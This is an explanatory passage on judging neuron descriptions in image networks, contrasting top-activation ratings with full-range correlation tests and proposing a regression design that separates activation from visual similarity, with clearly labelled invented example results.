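In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on descriptions written by computer programs. They gave people a description and 15 images at a time and asked them to select the images that contained what it described. The images could come from anywhere in the neuron's activation range. The researchers then calculated how closely those choices followed the neuron's activations. The usual method instead shows people the images that activate the neuron most strongly and asks how well a description fits them.

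Rating only the images that activate a neuron most strongly measures a description's recall (the share of those images that fit it) but not its precision (the share of images fitting it that strongly activate the neuron).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs strongly activate a unit because they show a dog's snout, and none of the other 950 shows one. The descriptions "dog's snout" and "animal" both fit all 50, so both have a recall of 100%. But if 200 of the 1,000 photographs show animals, "animal" has a precision of only 25%, because the other 150 don't activate the unit strongly. Someone who looks only at the 50 photographs that activate it most strongly won't see those 150.

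Correlation does reflect this mistake. If $a_i$ is the activation for image $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when the image fits the description and 0 otherwise, then

$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\sigma_c},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each. If the activation is 1 for the 50 photographs and 0 for the rest, the correlation is 1 for "dog's snout" but only 0.46 for "animal".

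Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked whether various scores respond to such mistakes in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. In one test they marked extra images as fitting a description, and in another they removed some of the correct marks. A good score should fall in both tests. On two layers of a network that recognises places, recall fell in at least 95% of cases when they removed marks, but never when they added them. Correlation fell in at least 99% of cases in both tests.

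A description can also be too narrow. "Brown dog's snout" might fit all the photographs that activate the unit most strongly but miss the white poodles that activate it a little less. Testing only the strongest photographs can't reveal that either.

The full-range test needs many images because most descriptions fit very few of them. If only 1% of photographs show a snout, a random sample of 90 will contain about one. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues therefore favored images with strong activations that an image-text model rated as likely to fit the description, then weighted the answers to correct for this choice. If their method was ten times as likely as random selection to pick an image, that image counted a tenth as much.

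Another problem is that raters make mistakes. They were wrong about 13% of the time in a preliminary test. If 10 of 1,000 photographs show a snout, a rater with this error rate would select about 9 of them and wrongly select about 129 others. The researchers reduced the effect of these errors by combining two people's answers with an estimate of how likely the description was to fit each image.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested five description methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, with 90 images per neuron. The best method's average correlations were 0.18 for ResNet-50 and 0.15 for the vision transformer when the calculation started by assuming that every image was equally likely to fit the description. They rose to 0.21 and 0.24 when the calculation also used the image-text model's guesses. The researchers say some newer methods did worse partly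 because those methods focused on the images that activated each neuron most strongly and produced descriptions that were too specific.

These low correlations can't be compared with the percentages in the standard trial. Activations vary continuously, but each photograph either fits a description or doesn't, which lowers the correlation. Rater errors lower it further, so even a correct description may have a correlation well below 1.

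Researchers could apply the same test to participants' written descriptions. Ruth writes "dogs' eyes", Paul writes "brown fur", and other people select the photographs that fit each description. Paul's description would fit brown rugs and horses that don't activate the unit. This would test only the descriptions, though, since Paul might notice more than he can put into words.

### A trial where similarity favours the wrong image

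A test of the eye unit can combine several of these controls. The reference images that strongly activate it show mostly brown dogs. The two query images are edited versions of the same photograph of a terrier, one with white fur and open eyes and the other with brown fur and closed eyes. The white terrier activates the unit more, but the brown one looks more like the references.

Researchers need many pairs, because someone could choose the white terrier in a single pair for an unrelated reason. Similarity should favour the positive query in a third of the pairs, the negative query in another third, and neither in the rest. The activation gap should be about the same in all three groups. Participants shouldn't get feedback, because they might learn to distrust similarity without learning anything about the units.

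A logistic regression can then estimate how much each difference influences people's choices. If $P$ is the probability that a participant chooses the left image,

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_a A+\beta_s S,$$

where $A$ is the left image's activation minus the right image's, and $S$ is the left image's $\Delta$ minus the right image's. The constant $\beta_0$ allows for a preference for one side of the screen. $\beta_a$ shows how strongly choices follow the activations when similarity is equal, and $\beta_s$ shows how strongly they follow similarity when the activations are equal.

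Here are invented results for Ruth, Paul and a third participant, Nina, who uses both kinds of information. $A$ is scaled so that the activation gap is 1, $S$ is 1, 0 or −1 from the positive query's side, and nobody prefers the left or the right:

| Participant | $\beta_a$ | $\beta_s$ | Similarity favours positive query | Similarity favours neither | Similarity favours negative query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
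| Ruth | 2.2 | 0.2 | 92% | 90% | 88% |
| Paul | 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Nina | 1.0 | 1.0 | 88% | 73% | 50% |

Most standard trials are probably like those in the fourth column. If every trial were, the three participants would be almost impossible to tell apart. The regression also couldn't separate the two coefficients, because activation and similarity would always favour the same image. But in 20 trials where similarity favours the negative query, we would expect Ruth to get about 18 right and Paul about 2.

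Averages across people can still hide differences between individuals. If half the participants were like Ruth and half like Paul, their combined scores would be 91%, 70% and 49%, much like Nina's. The regression should therefore let $\beta_a$ and $\beta_s$ vary between participants, which requires each participant to judge many units. *Local vs distributed representations* used a related model that allowed scores to differ between people and between units.

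A positive $\beta_a$ wouldn't prove that someone understands the unit. If the program misses some of the resemblance that Paul notices, and that resemblance tends to go with stronger activations, his $\beta_a$ will be positive even if he doesn't understand the unit. To reduce this problem, researchers could show a separate group one reference and one query at a time and ask how alike they look. These people wouldn't see what the references have in common, so their judgments would be a better measure of plain resemblance. Someone who looks for dogs' noses when the unit responds to eyes could also get a positive $\beta_a$, unless some of the pairs show one without the other.

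### When similarity is the signal

The main difficulty is that some units respond to appearance. If a unit responds to yellow and black, photographs that activate it will tend to share those colours with the references. A foil that resembles the references just as closely will probably also contain yellow and black, and so activate the unit. Matching foils to the activating photographs on similarity then removes most of the difference in activation between them.

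The regression has the same problem. If the correlation between $A$ and $S$ is 0.5, the uncertainty in $\beta_a$ is about 15% higher than if they were uncorrelated. If the correlation is 0.95, the uncertainty is about 3.2 times as high, and researchers need roughly ten times as many answers to get the same precision. These figures are exact only for ordinary linear regression, but they give a fair idea of how much precision is lost.

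Researchers might drop units for which they can't find conflicting pairs. This would bias the sample, probably leaving fewer units from the early layers, where units tend to respond to simple patterns. If they kept those units and used pairs whose activations barely differ, all participants' scores would fall, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that people don't understand units that respond to colour.

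Researchers can sometimes still test something narrower, such as whether people know that the arrangement of the colours matters, by comparing yellow and black stripes with yellow and black blotches. But if the unit responds to the colours alone, no choice of photographs will show that Ruth understands it better than Paul.
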